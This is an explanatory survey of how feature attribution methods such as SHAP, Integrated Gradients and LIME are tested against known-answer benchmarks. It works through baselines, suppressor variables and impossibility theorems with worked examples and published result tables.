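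A trained model may not use the signal planted in its data. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of labels that depend only on features A and B, where A is correlated with C and B with D. A model can be accurate using C and D alone, and a correct explanation of that model would fail a test whose answer key is A and B. Rawal and colleagues' principle that a score should take the model into account rules out a fixed answer key of this kind.

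*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) shows this happening in networks trained to recognise shapes pasted onto textured backgrounds. When every shape appeared equally often on every background, Integrated Gradients put 95% of its attribution inside the shape. When certain shapes usually came with certain backgrounds, the figure fell to 53%, while the network still classified 92.5% of test images correctly. The network had learned to use the background, so the lower figure doesn't mean that Integrated Gradients had become less accurate.

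OpenXAI's generator reduces the problem by making the features within each cluster independent, which leaves no substitutes like C and D. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the most accurate possible model must then follow the masks. But trained models are rarely that accurate. An accurate model also has to identify a point's cluster before it can apply the right weights, so it may depend on a feature that the mask for that cluster leaves out.

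### A benchmark in which the network learned noise

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, proposes a new method and tests it on three artificial datasets with 20 features, of which five or six affect the labels. In one dataset, three classes have the scores

x₀x₁ + x₂, x₃x₄ + x₅ and x₀x₃ + x₁x₄

and the label is the class with the highest score after the addition of some random noise. The answer key is gradient times input, computed on the score formula that produced the labels.

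The new method, AGOP-IxG, also multiplies the network's gradient g by the input, measured from the training average, but it first multiplies g by a matrix M. This matrix is built from the average of g·gᵀ over the training examples, keeping only the strongest directions. Multiplying by M pulls each explanation towards the features that matter across the whole training set.

| Method | Rank correlation, linear | Rank correlation, interaction | Attribution on noise features, linear | Attribution on noise features, interaction |
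|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 | 0.53 | 7% | 40% |
| LIME | 0.70 | 0.23 | 17% | 63% |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.47 | 16% | 50% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.43 | 25% | 53% |
| Gradient times input | 0.52 | 0.43 | 30% | 54% |

The rank correlations look misleadingly low. On the linear data, 15 features have a true attribution of zero, so they tie for last place. An explanation that ranked the other five perfectly but gave these 15 small, unequal scores would have a rank correlation of only 0.76, so AGOP-IxG's 0.71 is close to the practical maximum.

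Software computes gradient times input exactly, and the answer key uses the same calculation, so the gap between them in the last row of the table must come from a difference between the network and the formula that produced the labels. On the two nonlinear datasets, the network got every training label right, including those changed by random noise, so it probably learned to use some irrelevant features. Katakam scores only correctly classified examples to limit this problem, but a network can still reach the right class partly by using irrelevant features.

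AGOP-IxG may therefore score well because it filters out quirks the network really has. That would help someone learning which features drive the labels, but an auditor would want to see the quirks.

### Images with removable parts

The known answer can instead come from experiments on the trained model, if the inputs are easy to alter. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses 50 species of cartoon bird, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail, chosen from 2,592 possible combinations. The program that draws the birds can redraw any of them without its beak and fill in the background behind it. The beak's known importance is how much the model's score for the correct species falls when the beak is removed.

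This resembles a deletion test, but it avoids the problem that deletion produces inputs unlike the training data, which makes the results hard to interpret. Hesse and colleagues randomly removed parts from half of the training images and trained the models to predict every species that matched the remaining parts. A bird without a beak therefore resembles the training data, and the change in the model's output comes from the missing beak.

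To score a method, they add up its attributions within each of the five parts, rank the parts by these totals, and compare that ranking with the known order. The table gives the average rank correlation for three image networks, converted from the published scores, which run from 0 to 1. RISE, a model-agnostic method, covers random areas of the image and averages the patterns that left the output high.

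| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| RISE | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Gradient times input | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The best method differs between networks, so a test on one network is a poor guide to another. Most methods did better at finding which parts mattered than at ranking them. LIME is missing because Hesse and colleagues used a version that only marks areas as important or unimportant. They entered zeros for it on the ranking test, which pulled its overall average down to about 0.3, so that average shouldn't count against LIME.

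The researchers acknowledge that removing one part at a time has a weakness, because it assumes the model treats each part separately. Suppose a network recognises a species if it sees either the right beak or the right tail. Removing either part alone changes nothing, so both get a known importance of zero. An explanation that divided the importance between them would then look wrong. Hesse and colleagues partly cover this case with another test, which accepts any set of parts that is enough to identify the species.

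The assumption also favours certain models. Of the 24 combinations of model and method, the one with the highest overall score used BagNet, a network that examines small patches of the image and adds up the results. Its parts act almost separately, so it closely fits the key's assumption.

### Models set by hand

The strictest design involves no training. For the tests on tabular data in XAI-Units, Lee and colleagues set the parameters of small neural networks by hand, so they know exactly what each network computes. Each network isolates one kind of behaviour, much as a unit test in software checks one function at a time. One network returns a weighted sum. In another, a categorical feature changes the weight of a number ("interaction"), and in a third it cancels the number's effect ("conflict"). A conflict might arise in a hospital model that treats a normal temperature as a good sign unless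 the patient has just taken a drug that lowers fever. The package also includes image tests and a language model fine-tuned to react to a trigger word.

The researchers ran the methods through Captum and repeated each test on an ordinary network trained on the same data. The table gives the mean squared error, where lower is better.

| Method | Weighted sum | Interaction | Conflict | Conflict, trained network |
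|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.108 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.060 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.055 | 0.068 |
| LIME | 0.000 | 0.099 | 0.179 | 0.253 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.128 | 0.470 | 0.574 |

Every method in the table passed the weighted-sum test. On conflicts, the gradient methods assigned zero to both features. This happens because the cancelling feature switches off the neuron that carries the number, so the gradient through that neuron becomes zero.

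KernelSHAP's errors are more likely to come from too few samples than from its use of a linear model, which is the cause Lee and colleagues give. With enough samples, the linear fit returns exact Shapley values however nonlinear the function is, and Shapley value sampling, which estimates the same values, did much better.

The best argument for hand-set models is an error they exposed in Captum. One test uses a classifier in which some features add the same amount to the score of every class, so they can't affect the probabilities. Captum's version of DeepLIFT gave these features large attributions, with an average error of 62.9, while the other methods had zero error. The error came from a normalisation step that the original DeepLIFT paper recommends for logits, but that Captum applied to probabilities. When the researchers explained the logits and normalised those instead, the error fell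 to zero. On the trained network the error was only 0.002, so a test on trained models alone would probably have missed the fault.

### Nine methods on three kinds of data

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the FunnyBirds design to other kinds of data and tested nine methods, counting two variants of one method separately. Their images are black-and-white silhouettes of the birds, classified by a ResNet-50 network. For time series, they traced each silhouette's outline and recorded its distance from the centre, giving up to 1,251 numbers per bird. Removing a wing from the drawing changes the corresponding part of the series. A linear classifier then identified the species from features extracted by random filters.

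The table has three features, each with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The label depends on whether

0.5·sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25·sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125·sin(πx₃/2)

is above 0.6, and the model is a neural network with three hidden layers. The F1 scores of the three models were 0.89 for images, 0.63 for time series and 0.98 for the table. A weak model doesn't spoil the test, since the key comes from the model's own outputs.

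The main score is similarity. After scaling the explanation e and the key g so that each adds up to 1, it is

SIM = Σ min(eⱼ, gⱼ)

which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. An explanation of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and a key of (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) give 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.6.

LORE learns rules from artificial neighbours of the input, and T-SHAP is a version of SHAP for time series. The table gives the better of its two variants.

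| Method | Images | Time series | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | – | 0.98 |
| LORE | – | – | 0.78 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.007 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.52 | – |
| T-SHAP | – | 0.42 | – |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that no method is reliably close to the known answer across all three kinds of data. However, the low image scores need careful interpretation because they are averages. Integrated Gradients averaged 0.38 with a standard deviation of 0.43, near the maximum of 0.49 for scores between 0 and 1 with that average. A standard deviation that high requires most scores to be close to 0 or 1. The method apparently matched the known answer well on some birds and missed it almost completely on others, so the average describes few of them.

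A second measure reverses the order of the methods on images. It tests whether a method gives higher scores to important pixels than to randomly chosen ones, and guessing would score 0.5. LIME, which had the lowest similarity, scored 0.93, while Integrated Gradients scored 0.51. LIME and KernelSHAP both assigned scores to regions cut out by a separate program, which separates the bird from the background well. They located the bird but distributed importance poorly among its parts.

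KernelSHAP's results depend partly on its settings, and it used only 25 samples on the images and the table. An image can have dozens of regions, so 25 samples are probably too few to estimate a score for each. On the table, three features have only eight on/off combinations. 25 samples should cover most of them, so more samples would probably not have raised the 0.60 by much.

The similarity of 0.007 on time series has other possible causes. The researchers point out that KernelSHAP treated every time step as a separate feature, and that they used few background series to save time. KernelSHAP's default feature selection may also have contributed. If it kept only ten steps of a series with 1,251 equally important ones, the similarity could not exceed 10/1,251, or about 0.008.

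### The answer key is also an attribution rule

The gradient's 0.98 on the table looks like a triumph, but the key almost guarantees it. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define a feature's true importance there as the change in output when the feature drops by one step:

gⱼ = f(x) − f(x with xⱼ lowered by 0.01) ≈ 0.01 · ∂f/∂xⱼ

After scaling, this is practically the gradient, so a correctly computed explanation of another kind would still fail. For example, suppose the sines are replaced with a plain weighted sum, f = 0.5x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.125x₃, and the input is (0.2, 0.8, 0.8). The key is proportional to the weights, which gives (0.57, 0.29, 0.14). Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline multiplies each weight by its feature and gives (0.25, 0.50, 0.25). The similarity is 0.25 + 0.29 + 0.14 = 0.68, close to the study's 0.64, although neither calculation contains an error. If the key had measured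 the effect of setting each feature to zero, Integrated Gradients would have scored 1 and the gradient 0.68.

The answer key for images, unlike the table's, measures the effect of removing a whole part. The gradient's score therefore fell from 0.98 on the table to 0.38 on images both because the two keys measure different things and because the image data are harder.

Other benchmarks have the same feature. For each one, the table names the method whose formula comes closest to the key.

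| Benchmark | Answer key | Closest method |
|---|---|---|
| XAI-Bench | exact Shapley values | SHAPR |
| OpenXAI, logistic regression | the model's coefficients | gradient |
| AGOP-IxG | gradient times input on the labelling formula | gradient times input |
| FunnyBirds | fall in score without one part | occlusion |
| XAI-Units, most tables | change when features go to zero | occlusion |
| Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, table | change when a feature drops by 0.01 | gradient |

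On the HELOC credit data, Agarwal and colleagues compared explanations of a logistic regression with its coefficients. The gradient, SmoothGrad and OpenXAI's version of Integrated Gradients had a rank correlation of 1, while SHAP and gradient times input had 0.29. But the gradient of a logistic regression always equals its coefficients multiplied by the same positive number, while SHAP can rank the features differently even without any estimation error.

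Setting a model's weights by hand makes its function known exactly, but still leaves open how to divide its output among the inputs. XAI-Units has two answer keys that contradict each other. Suppose f(x, c) = x when c = 0 and f(x, c) = 0 when c = 1, and the input to explain is x = 3, c = 1. This function is both a conflict, because c cancels x, and an interaction, because c changes the weight of x from 1 to 0.

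- *Conflict key.* Set c to zero first, and the output rises from 0 to 3, so c gets −3. Then set x to zero, and the output falls back to 0, so x gets 3.
- *Interaction key.* Set x to zero first, and the output stays at 0, so x gets 0. Then set c to zero, and the output still stays at 0, so c gets 0.

The Shapley value averages the two orders and gives 1.5 to x and −1.5 to c. The zeros from the gradient methods have a squared error of 9 per feature under the conflict key, compared with 2.25 for the Shapley values, but no error under the interaction key. Much of the error of Shapley value sampling on conflicts may come from this choice of order rather than from sampling.

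Another answer key in XAI-Units contradicts the purpose of its test. The test covers features whose value of zero carries information, such as a heart rate of zero, which Lee and colleagues say should get a nonzero attribution. But their formula for the correct answer sets the feature to zero and records the change in output, so a feature that is already zero gets an attribution of zero.

These problems affect some known-answer tests less than others. If a method is meant to compute Shapley values, exact Shapley values are the right standard for testing its software, as the comparison between KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP showed. An answer key can also simply list the features that can't change the output. A method that claims to describe the effect of changing the model's inputs should give those features zero, however it divides credit among the rest. A test of this kind exposed the DeepLIFT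 error.

### Suppressor variables

Suppressor variables are features that are useless for prediction on their own but help a model use another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model may need a patient's age to determine whether a reading is high. A reading of 150 where 140 is typical would then give the same risk as a reading of 130 where 120 is typical.

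In numbers, let z be the disease signal and d the effect of age, unrelated to z. The model sees the blood pressure x₁ = z + d and the age effect x₂ = d, and it computes

f = x₁ − x₂ = z

which is exactly right. For z = 1 and d = 0.5, the inputs are 1.5 and 0.5. With a zero baseline, occlusion, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values all give 1.5 to blood pressure and −0.5 to age.

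Whether the −0.5 is a mistake depends on the definition of importance. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) counts a feature as important only if it has a statistical association with the outcome. Age has none, so its correct attribution would be zero, and all four methods fail. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes this kind of importance from influence on the model's decision. If importance means influence on the decision, the methods are right, because without age the model would have predicted 1.5.

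The result is still a useful warning, because a doctor who saw a large attribution for age might wrongly conclude that the disease is more or less common in older people. But a test that fails a method whenever it credits a suppressor measures whether the method's output can safely be read as a fact about the disease, which is different from whether the output is faithful to the model.

Requiring an association can also exclude features that matter. Suppose an outcome occurs when exactly one of two switches is on, and each switch is on half the time at random. Neither switch alone is associated with the outcome, but together they determine it. *cc-Shapley* (2026) points out that measures that consider one feature at a time give zero in such cases. It also explains why suppressors are useful to models: age and disease are unrelated in the population, but they become related among people with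 the same blood pressure, an effect statisticians call collider bias.

### Whether the results transfer to real models

The most common objection to known-answer tests is that toy problems are too unlike real ones. A bank's model may have hundreds of correlated features, and a method that works on three independent features may fail on it. Liu and colleagues concede that "there is almost certainly a gap between synthetic and real-world datasets".

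Supporters can reply that failing an easy test is informative even though passing one proves little, just as a scale that misreads a standard weight needs repair whatever it will be used to weigh. Lee and colleagues add that their tests copy situations that occur in practice, such as interacting features, and that only a synthetic model can guarantee the expected behaviour.

The reply works if the toy problem is easier for the method than the real one, but a network that is simple for a person to describe may not be easier for the method to explain. On the conflict test, the error of Integrated Gradients was 0.175 on the hand-set network but 0.060 on the trained one, slightly lower than that of Shapley value sampling. Lee and colleagues suggest that a trained network spreads the conflict over many neurons, so fewer gradients fall to zero. For networks that compute a logical OR, the error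 of gradient times input fell even more, from 3.29 to 0.07. Someone who judged these methods by the hand-set networks would have expected much larger errors on the trained ones.

There is some evidence, mostly indirect, that results on artificial data transfer to real data. Hesse and colleagues tried using real photographs as backgrounds and adding textures to the birds, and their results hardly changed. They also note that several of their findings match earlier work on natural images. This is encouraging, but it is a mild test because other studies had already reported those findings. They recommend using FunnyBirds alongside benchmarks on natural images.

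Liu and colleagues simulated a real dataset of wines with 11 chemical measurements by generating artificial wines with the same correlations and rating them with a model based on the real wines. They then trained the same types of model on the real and the simulated data and explained predictions for the same real wines. The explanations were similar, so the simulation apparently produced similar models. The best method on the simulated wines may still not be the best on the real ones. This can't be checked, because scoring methods on the real wines requires their exact distribution, which nobody knows. Still, users who simulate their own dataset this way get a more relevant test than a generic benchmark provides.

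Katakam compared methods on artificial and real data, using a different test for each. AGOP-IxG had the highest rank correlation on all three artificial datasets. On real data, where the test was remove-and-retrain, it came last of five methods for predicting income and third for credit card default. LIME came last on both nonlinear artificial datasets but first on credit card default. The real-data scores differed by less than 0.01, and remove-and-retrain was applied to each method's average feature ranking instead of its individual explanations. The order could therefore have changed because of the new measure, the new data or differences too small to matter.

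## The view that there is no single correct attribution to find

Even when researchers set a model's weights by hand, they had to choose a rule for dividing its output among the features, and two reasonable rules gave contradictory reference attributions. Some researchers conclude that "How much did this feature matter?" has no answer until someone specifies a baseline and which changes to the input to consider. On this view, two methods that disagree are usually measuring different things, and neither is correct independently of those choices.

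### One prediction, three baselines

The earlier example f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂² supports this view. At the input (2, 1), with a baseline of zeros, Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and occlusion give three different answers. The formula fully specifies the model, so more data or computing power wouldn't settle which answer is right.

Two numbers can't describe everything the function does. Removing x₁ lowers the output by 2, removing x₂ lowers it by 2, and removing both also lowers it by 2. To predict all three changes by addition, the attributions would need φ₁ = 2, φ₂ = 2 and φ₁ + φ₂ = 2, which is impossible. Every method therefore keeps only some of this information.

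Changing the baseline also changes the attributions. With a baseline of (1, 1), the output starts at 1, and switching on x₁ raises it to 2 in either order. Switching on x₂ does nothing, because x₂ is 1 in both the baseline and the input. The Shapley values therefore change from (1, 1) to (1, 0).

| Baseline | Output there | Shapley values | Integrated Gradients | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
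| (0, 0) | 0 | (1, 1) | (2/3, 4/3) | (2, 2) |
| (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (2, 0) | 0 | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |

The Shapley value gives x₂ half, none or all of the credit for the same prediction, depending on the baseline. The three methods agree in the last two rows because only one feature differs from the baseline, so there is no joint effect to divide. The gradient doesn't use a baseline, so it is (1, 4) in every row. Its value of 4 for x₂ is consistent with the zero in the second row because the output would change quickly if x₂ changed, but x₂ equals its baseline value in that row.

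The same thing happens with loans. A low income may explain most of a refusal when the applicant is compared with the average applicant, but it explains none of it when the comparison is with a successful applicant on the same income. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore treats dependence on the baseline as correct behaviour. It criticises researchers only for not stating their baseline or for presenting the result as the one true attribution.

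### Making the choices explicit

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that 26 existing methods all measure the effect of removing groups of features from a model. They call these methods removal-based explanations, and three choices define each one:

- how the method removes features
- which behaviour of the model it explains
- how it summarises each feature's influence

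| Method | Removes features by using | Explains | Summarises by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | zeros | the prediction | removing one feature |
| PredDiff | the conditional distribution | the prediction | removing one feature |
| KernelSHAP | the marginal distribution | the prediction | Shapley value |
| RISE | zeros | the prediction | average output when the feature is present |
| Permutation test | the marginal distribution | error over a dataset | removing one feature |
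| SAGE | the conditional distribution | error over a dataset | Shapley value |

The choice of which model behaviour to explain can affect the attribution as much as the method of removing features. Suppose a feature raises the predicted risk of a borrower who later repays. An explanation of the prediction shows that the feature raised the predicted risk, while an explanation of the model's error on that borrower shows that the feature increased the error.

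The three choices can be combined freely, and Covert and colleagues mixed them to build and compare more than 60 new methods. A user can therefore find the cause of a disagreement by changing one choice at a time. For example, on x₁·x₂² with a baseline of zeros, occlusion and Shapley values remove features in the same way and explain the same output. Occlusion gives (2, 2) and Shapley values give (1, 1) only because they summarise the results differently.

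The 26 methods don't include the gradient or Integrated Gradients. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey that also covers these two, lists five choices, not all of which apply to every method.

| Choice | Question it answers | Methods it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does it mean for a feature to be absent? | KernelSHAP, TreeSHAP |
| Reference, or baseline | Compared with what? | Integrated Gradients, DeepLift |
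| Path | By what route from the baseline to the input? | Integrated Gradients |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as nearby? | LIME, occlusion, RISE |
| Conservation rule | What does the method pass back through the layers? | LRP, DeepLift |

The path is the least obvious of these. Integrated Gradients follows a straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 1) and gives (2/3, 4/3). A path that changes x₁ first and then x₂ gives (0, 2), because the output stays at zero until x₂ changes. The opposite order gives (2, 0), and averaging the two results gives the Shapley values, (1, 1). All four attributions add up to 2, so checking the sum can't show which path is best.

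Defenders of a particular method can cite a proof that it is the only one meeting certain conditions, but the user still has to choose between sets of conditions. In 1953 Shapley proved that only one formula meets these four: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never changes the payoff gets nothing, and when two games are added together, each player's shares add too. The proof takes the payoff for every set of players as given, but in machine learning someone has to define that payoff by deciding what happens to absent features. Researchers have also found conditions that single out the straight-line path of Integrated Gradients.

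### Filling in absent features

A program can fill in absent features from their marginal distribution or from their distribution conditional on the present features. Chen and colleagues compared the resulting Shapley values, which are called interventional in the first case and observational in the second.

Suppose a lender records whether each applicant has a mortgage (x₁ = 1) and owns a home (x₂ = 1). Half the applicants in the data have both, half have neither, and nobody has only one. The model's risk score is

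f = x₁ + 4x₁(1 − x₂)

which is 0 for applicants with neither, 1 for those with both, and 5 for a mortgage without a home, a combination the model never met in training. The table shows the average score for an applicant with both, when the program knows only some of the features.

| Features present | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| mortgage | 3 | 1 |
| home | 0.5 | 1 |
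| both | 1 | 1 |

The marginal Shapley values are 1.5 for the mortgage and −1 for the home. The conditional ones are 0.25 each. Both pairs add up to 0.5, the applicant's score minus the average.

The −1 depends entirely on the score of 5 for an applicant who doesn't exist. An engineer checking how the model would treat such a person needs to see the −1. A loan officer who wants to know how home ownership relates to scores among real applicants could easily misread it, since real homeowners score higher than everyone else.

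As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recounts, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommended marginal values for almost every purpose because conditional values confuse association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland preferred conditional values for risk management because marginal values require running the model on points that never occur in the data.

Covert and colleagues defend the conditional approach as the only one consistent with the standard axioms of probability. In the example, an observer who knows only that an applicant has a mortgage should expect a score of 1, because every such applicant scores 1. The marginal figure of 3 is not the expected score of any group in the data. This is a good argument for using the conditional approach to study what we can infer about the score from the features, but it has less force for an auditor who wants to know how the model uses each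 input, whatever the data look like.

Conditional values are also much harder to compute, since they require an estimate of how all the features vary together. Software often uses the marginal distribution instead, as KernelSHAP does by default, even though the original definition of SHAP is conditional. Readers can't tell what a reported "Shapley value" means unless the report names the distribution.

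### Tracing disagreement to interactions and dependence

*GRANITE* develops these observations into a theory of why removal-based explanations disagree. When two methods explain the same behaviour, it attributes their disagreement to how they treat interactions between features and how they fill in absent features.

For interactions, it distinguishes three kinds of effect. The pure effect of a feature is the change in output when it comes on alone. The full effect is the change when it comes on last, after all the others. The partial effect is the Shapley value. For x₁·x₂² at (2, 1), with a baseline of zeros, they are:

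| Effect | x₁ | x₂ | Share of the joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | 0 | 0 | none |
| Partial | 1 | 1 | half |
| Full | 2 | 2 | all |

In general, if two explanations fill in absent features in the same way, the gap between their attributions for a feature is a weighted sum of that feature's interactions with others. Without interactions, the three effects are equal. By a second theorem, if two methods treat interactions alike but fill in absent features differently, the gap depends only on how far the conditional distribution differs from the marginal one, and it disappears when the features are independent.

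The paper illustrates both with the model

f = 3x₁x₂ + x₃ + 2x₄

where x₂ and x₃ are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and x₄ follows a normal distribution centred on x₃ with a standard deviation of 1. The pure marginal effect of x₁ is zero, because positive and negative values of x₂ cancel out, while its full effect is 3x₁x₂. The pure marginal effect of x₄ is 2x₄. Its conditional counterpart adds the expected value of x₃, since a high x₄ suggests that x₃ is 1. At x₄ = 1, the two values are 2 and 2.76.

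GRANITE then splits the data into regions where the methods agree more closely. It works like a decision tree, trying many splits and keeping the one that reduces disagreement most. Splitting on x₂ makes the pure and full effects of x₁ equal in each region, and splitting on x₃ does the same for the marginal and conditional effects of x₄.

The splits also change what the attributions measure. Among inputs with x₃ = 1, the average x₄ is 1, so an input with x₄ = 1 now gets an attribution of zero instead of 2 or 2.76. The methods agree because each compares the input with a narrower group. The zero is correct for that group, but it doesn't show that 2 or 2.76 was wrong.

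On hourly bicycle rental data, the approach removed most of the disagreement for three kinds of model. A single split left 26 to 30% of the original gap between full and pure effects on individual predictions, and three levels of splits, which make at most eight regions, left 3 to 4%. For marginal and conditional effects, three levels left 11 to 16%. The regions also made sense. For example, one split separated working days, when rentals peak at rush hour, from other days, when they peak in the afternoon. According to the paper, effects that change smoothly may need many regions, which would make the result hard to read. The theory also doesn't cover sampling error or gradient-based methods such as Integrated Gradients, whose attribution for x₁·x₂², (2/3, 4/3), is not a pure, partial or full effect.

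### A no-free-lunch theorem

The baseline determines what a prediction is compared with, but an explanation also depends on which changes to the input it covers. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* shows that eight common methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion and the gradient, all fit a linear function to the model. They differ in the set of altered inputs they use for the fit, called the neighbourhood, and in how they measure the error. For example, occlusion removes single features, while SmoothGrad adds random noise and fits the function to the model's gradients.

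The paper's no-free-lunch theorem concerns explaining a model f with a function g from some class G of simple functions. Let d(f, G) be the smallest worst-case error that any function in G can achieve over all inputs. If g fits f to within a small error ε in one neighbourhood, there is always another neighbourhood where g's worst error is at least d(f, G).

A model with one feature, f = x² for x between 0 and 2, illustrates this. The tangent at x = 1 is 2x − 1, which stays within 0.01 of the model between x = 0.9 and x = 1.1. The best straight line over the whole range is 2x − 0.5, which is off by as much as 0.5, so d(f, G) = 0.5 if error means absolute difference. Every straight line must therefore be off by at least 0.5 somewhere, and the tangent is off by 1 at both ends of the range.

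The theorem assumes very little about G, the neighbourhood or the measure of error. But it is trivial if the model itself belongs to G, because then d(f, G) = 0 and one explanation can be right everywhere, as with a linear explanation of a linear model. It also does not specify how far away the bad neighbourhood is. A user who asks only about changes of up to 0.1 around x = 1 loses nothing by using the tangent. Once the user has fixed the neighbourhood and the measure of error, a best explanation exists, namely the linear function with the smallest error there.

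In an experiment on a neural network that predicted life expectancy, the methods best at identifying unimportant features varied with the test, as expected. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were best when the test replaced features with zero, and the gradient and SmoothGrad were best when it added noise.

The paper also proposes choosing a method that recovers the model exactly when the model is as simple as the explanation. For continuous features, this favours the gradient and SmoothGrad, which return a linear model's coefficients, over methods that return each coefficient multiplied by the feature's value. But this preference assumes that the user wants to know the coefficients, and both kinds of number were useful in the earlier investment example.

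### What the impossibility theorem rules out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger result about a narrower group of methods. It examines what a user can infer from an attribution about how the model behaves near an input, such as whether slightly raising an applicant's income would raise or lower the score.

The theorem covers methods that are complete, so that their attributions add up to the change from the baseline, and linear. "Linear" has a special meaning here: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorem also needs two assumptions:

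- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the range the user is asking about.
- The possible models include functions that behave in either of the two ways the user wants to tell apart inside that range, and that consist of two linear pieces outside it. Moderately large neural networks meet this condition.

Suppose the user picks any rule for deciding between the two behaviours from the attribution. Sensitivity and specificity are the rates at which the rule correctly identifies each behaviour, for the model on which it does worst. The theorem states that

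specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is no better than a rule that ignores the attribution and tosses a coin.

Three models, each with a single feature, show why. The input is x = 1, the baseline is 0, and the user asks about the range from 0.5 to 1.5.

| Model | From 0 to 0.5 | From 0.5 to 1.5 | Attribution, f(1) − f(0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | rises from 0 to 0.5 | rises from 0.5 to 1.5 | 1 |
| B | rises from 0 to 2 | falls from 2 to 0 | 1 |
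| C | falls from 5 to 2 | falls from 2 to 0 | −4 |

Models A and B have the same attribution, but their outputs move in opposite directions around x = 1. Models B and C are identical in the range the user cares about, but their attributions are 1 and −4. This happens because completeness forces the attribution to account for the full change in output between the baseline and the input. Linearity extends the construction to models with many features.

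The theorem is about what users can infer from attributions, not about whether methods disagree. Other accounts often state it more loosely. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* presents it as proof that no method can have all of a short list of desirable properties, which makes disagreement unavoidable. But every complete method gives A and B an attribution of 1, so SHAP and Integrated Gradients would agree perfectly here, and users still couldn't tell whether the output rises or falls.

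There are also several ways around the theorem, one of which is to know more about the model. If the user knew that f was a straight line from 0 to 1.5, an attribution of 1 could only mean that f rises. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) similarly concludes that common explanations tell the user nothing new about an arbitrary model, but become informative if the user can assume that the model is simple or robust. But knowing that a model is fairly simple may not be enough. For models of the form axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution, Bilodeau and colleagues found conditions under which the sign of a complete and linear attribution differs from the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time.

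For very small changes the gradient always works, because it measures the slope at the input and ignores the baseline. For larger changes, the user can query the model directly. Suppose the output never changes by more than L per unit of the feature, and the user wants to know whether it moves by at least ε within a distance δ. With n random queries, a simple test never raises a false alarm and detects a real effect with probability

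1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

For L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries give a 92% chance. The number of queries needed grows quickly with the number of features, reaching roughly 20,000 for ten features that change together.

Bilodeau and colleagues also trained neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, and compared the attributions with how the models behaved when one feature changed by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every test. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

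Some of the poor results on direction may come from how the researchers read the attributions. They predicted that raising a feature would raise the output if its attribution was above some threshold. Even on a linear model, an attribution measured from the average is w(x − average), which is negative for a feature with a positive weight and a below-average value. Measured from the feature's minimum, the attribution always has the same sign as the weight. This may partly explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better with a baseline of minimum values than with one of averages. The theorem doesn't have this weakness, since it covers every possible rule for reading the attributions.

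*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features can fail even on very simple functions with just one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups instead. For x₁·x₂², a single score of 2 for the pair equals the loss from removing either feature or both, whereas no two separate scores could match all three losses.

### Whether any explanation becomes defensible

Critics can object that if each attribution is correct for some question, a company can pick the answer it wants and then find a question that fits. A bank accused of discriminating against women could explain why it rejected each woman by comparing her with a woman it approved. Sex would be the same in the input and the baseline, so its Shapley value would be zero, however heavily the model relied on it.

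Elangovan and Ting (2026) show in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* that the choice of explanation method can change which model looks more stable. They trained image networks to classify chest X-rays and measured the overlap between each network's heatmaps from before and after the final stage of training. InceptionV3 looked more stable than DenseNet201 with LayerCAM (0.78 against 0.70), but less stable with Grad-CAM++ (0.64 against 0.69). Both methods are related to Grad-CAM. Elangovan and Ting consider each result valid for its own method, but warn that a developer could publish only the flattering one.

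Even if people can choose which question an attribution answers, some answers to that question are wrong. For x₁·x₂² at (2, 1), with a baseline of zeros, the Shapley values are (1, 1). A program that returned (1.2, 0.8) would be wrong, even though those values also sum to 2. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists many popular methods that fail a stricter standard because they credit suppressor variables. People who reject that standard can still agree on which methods meet it.

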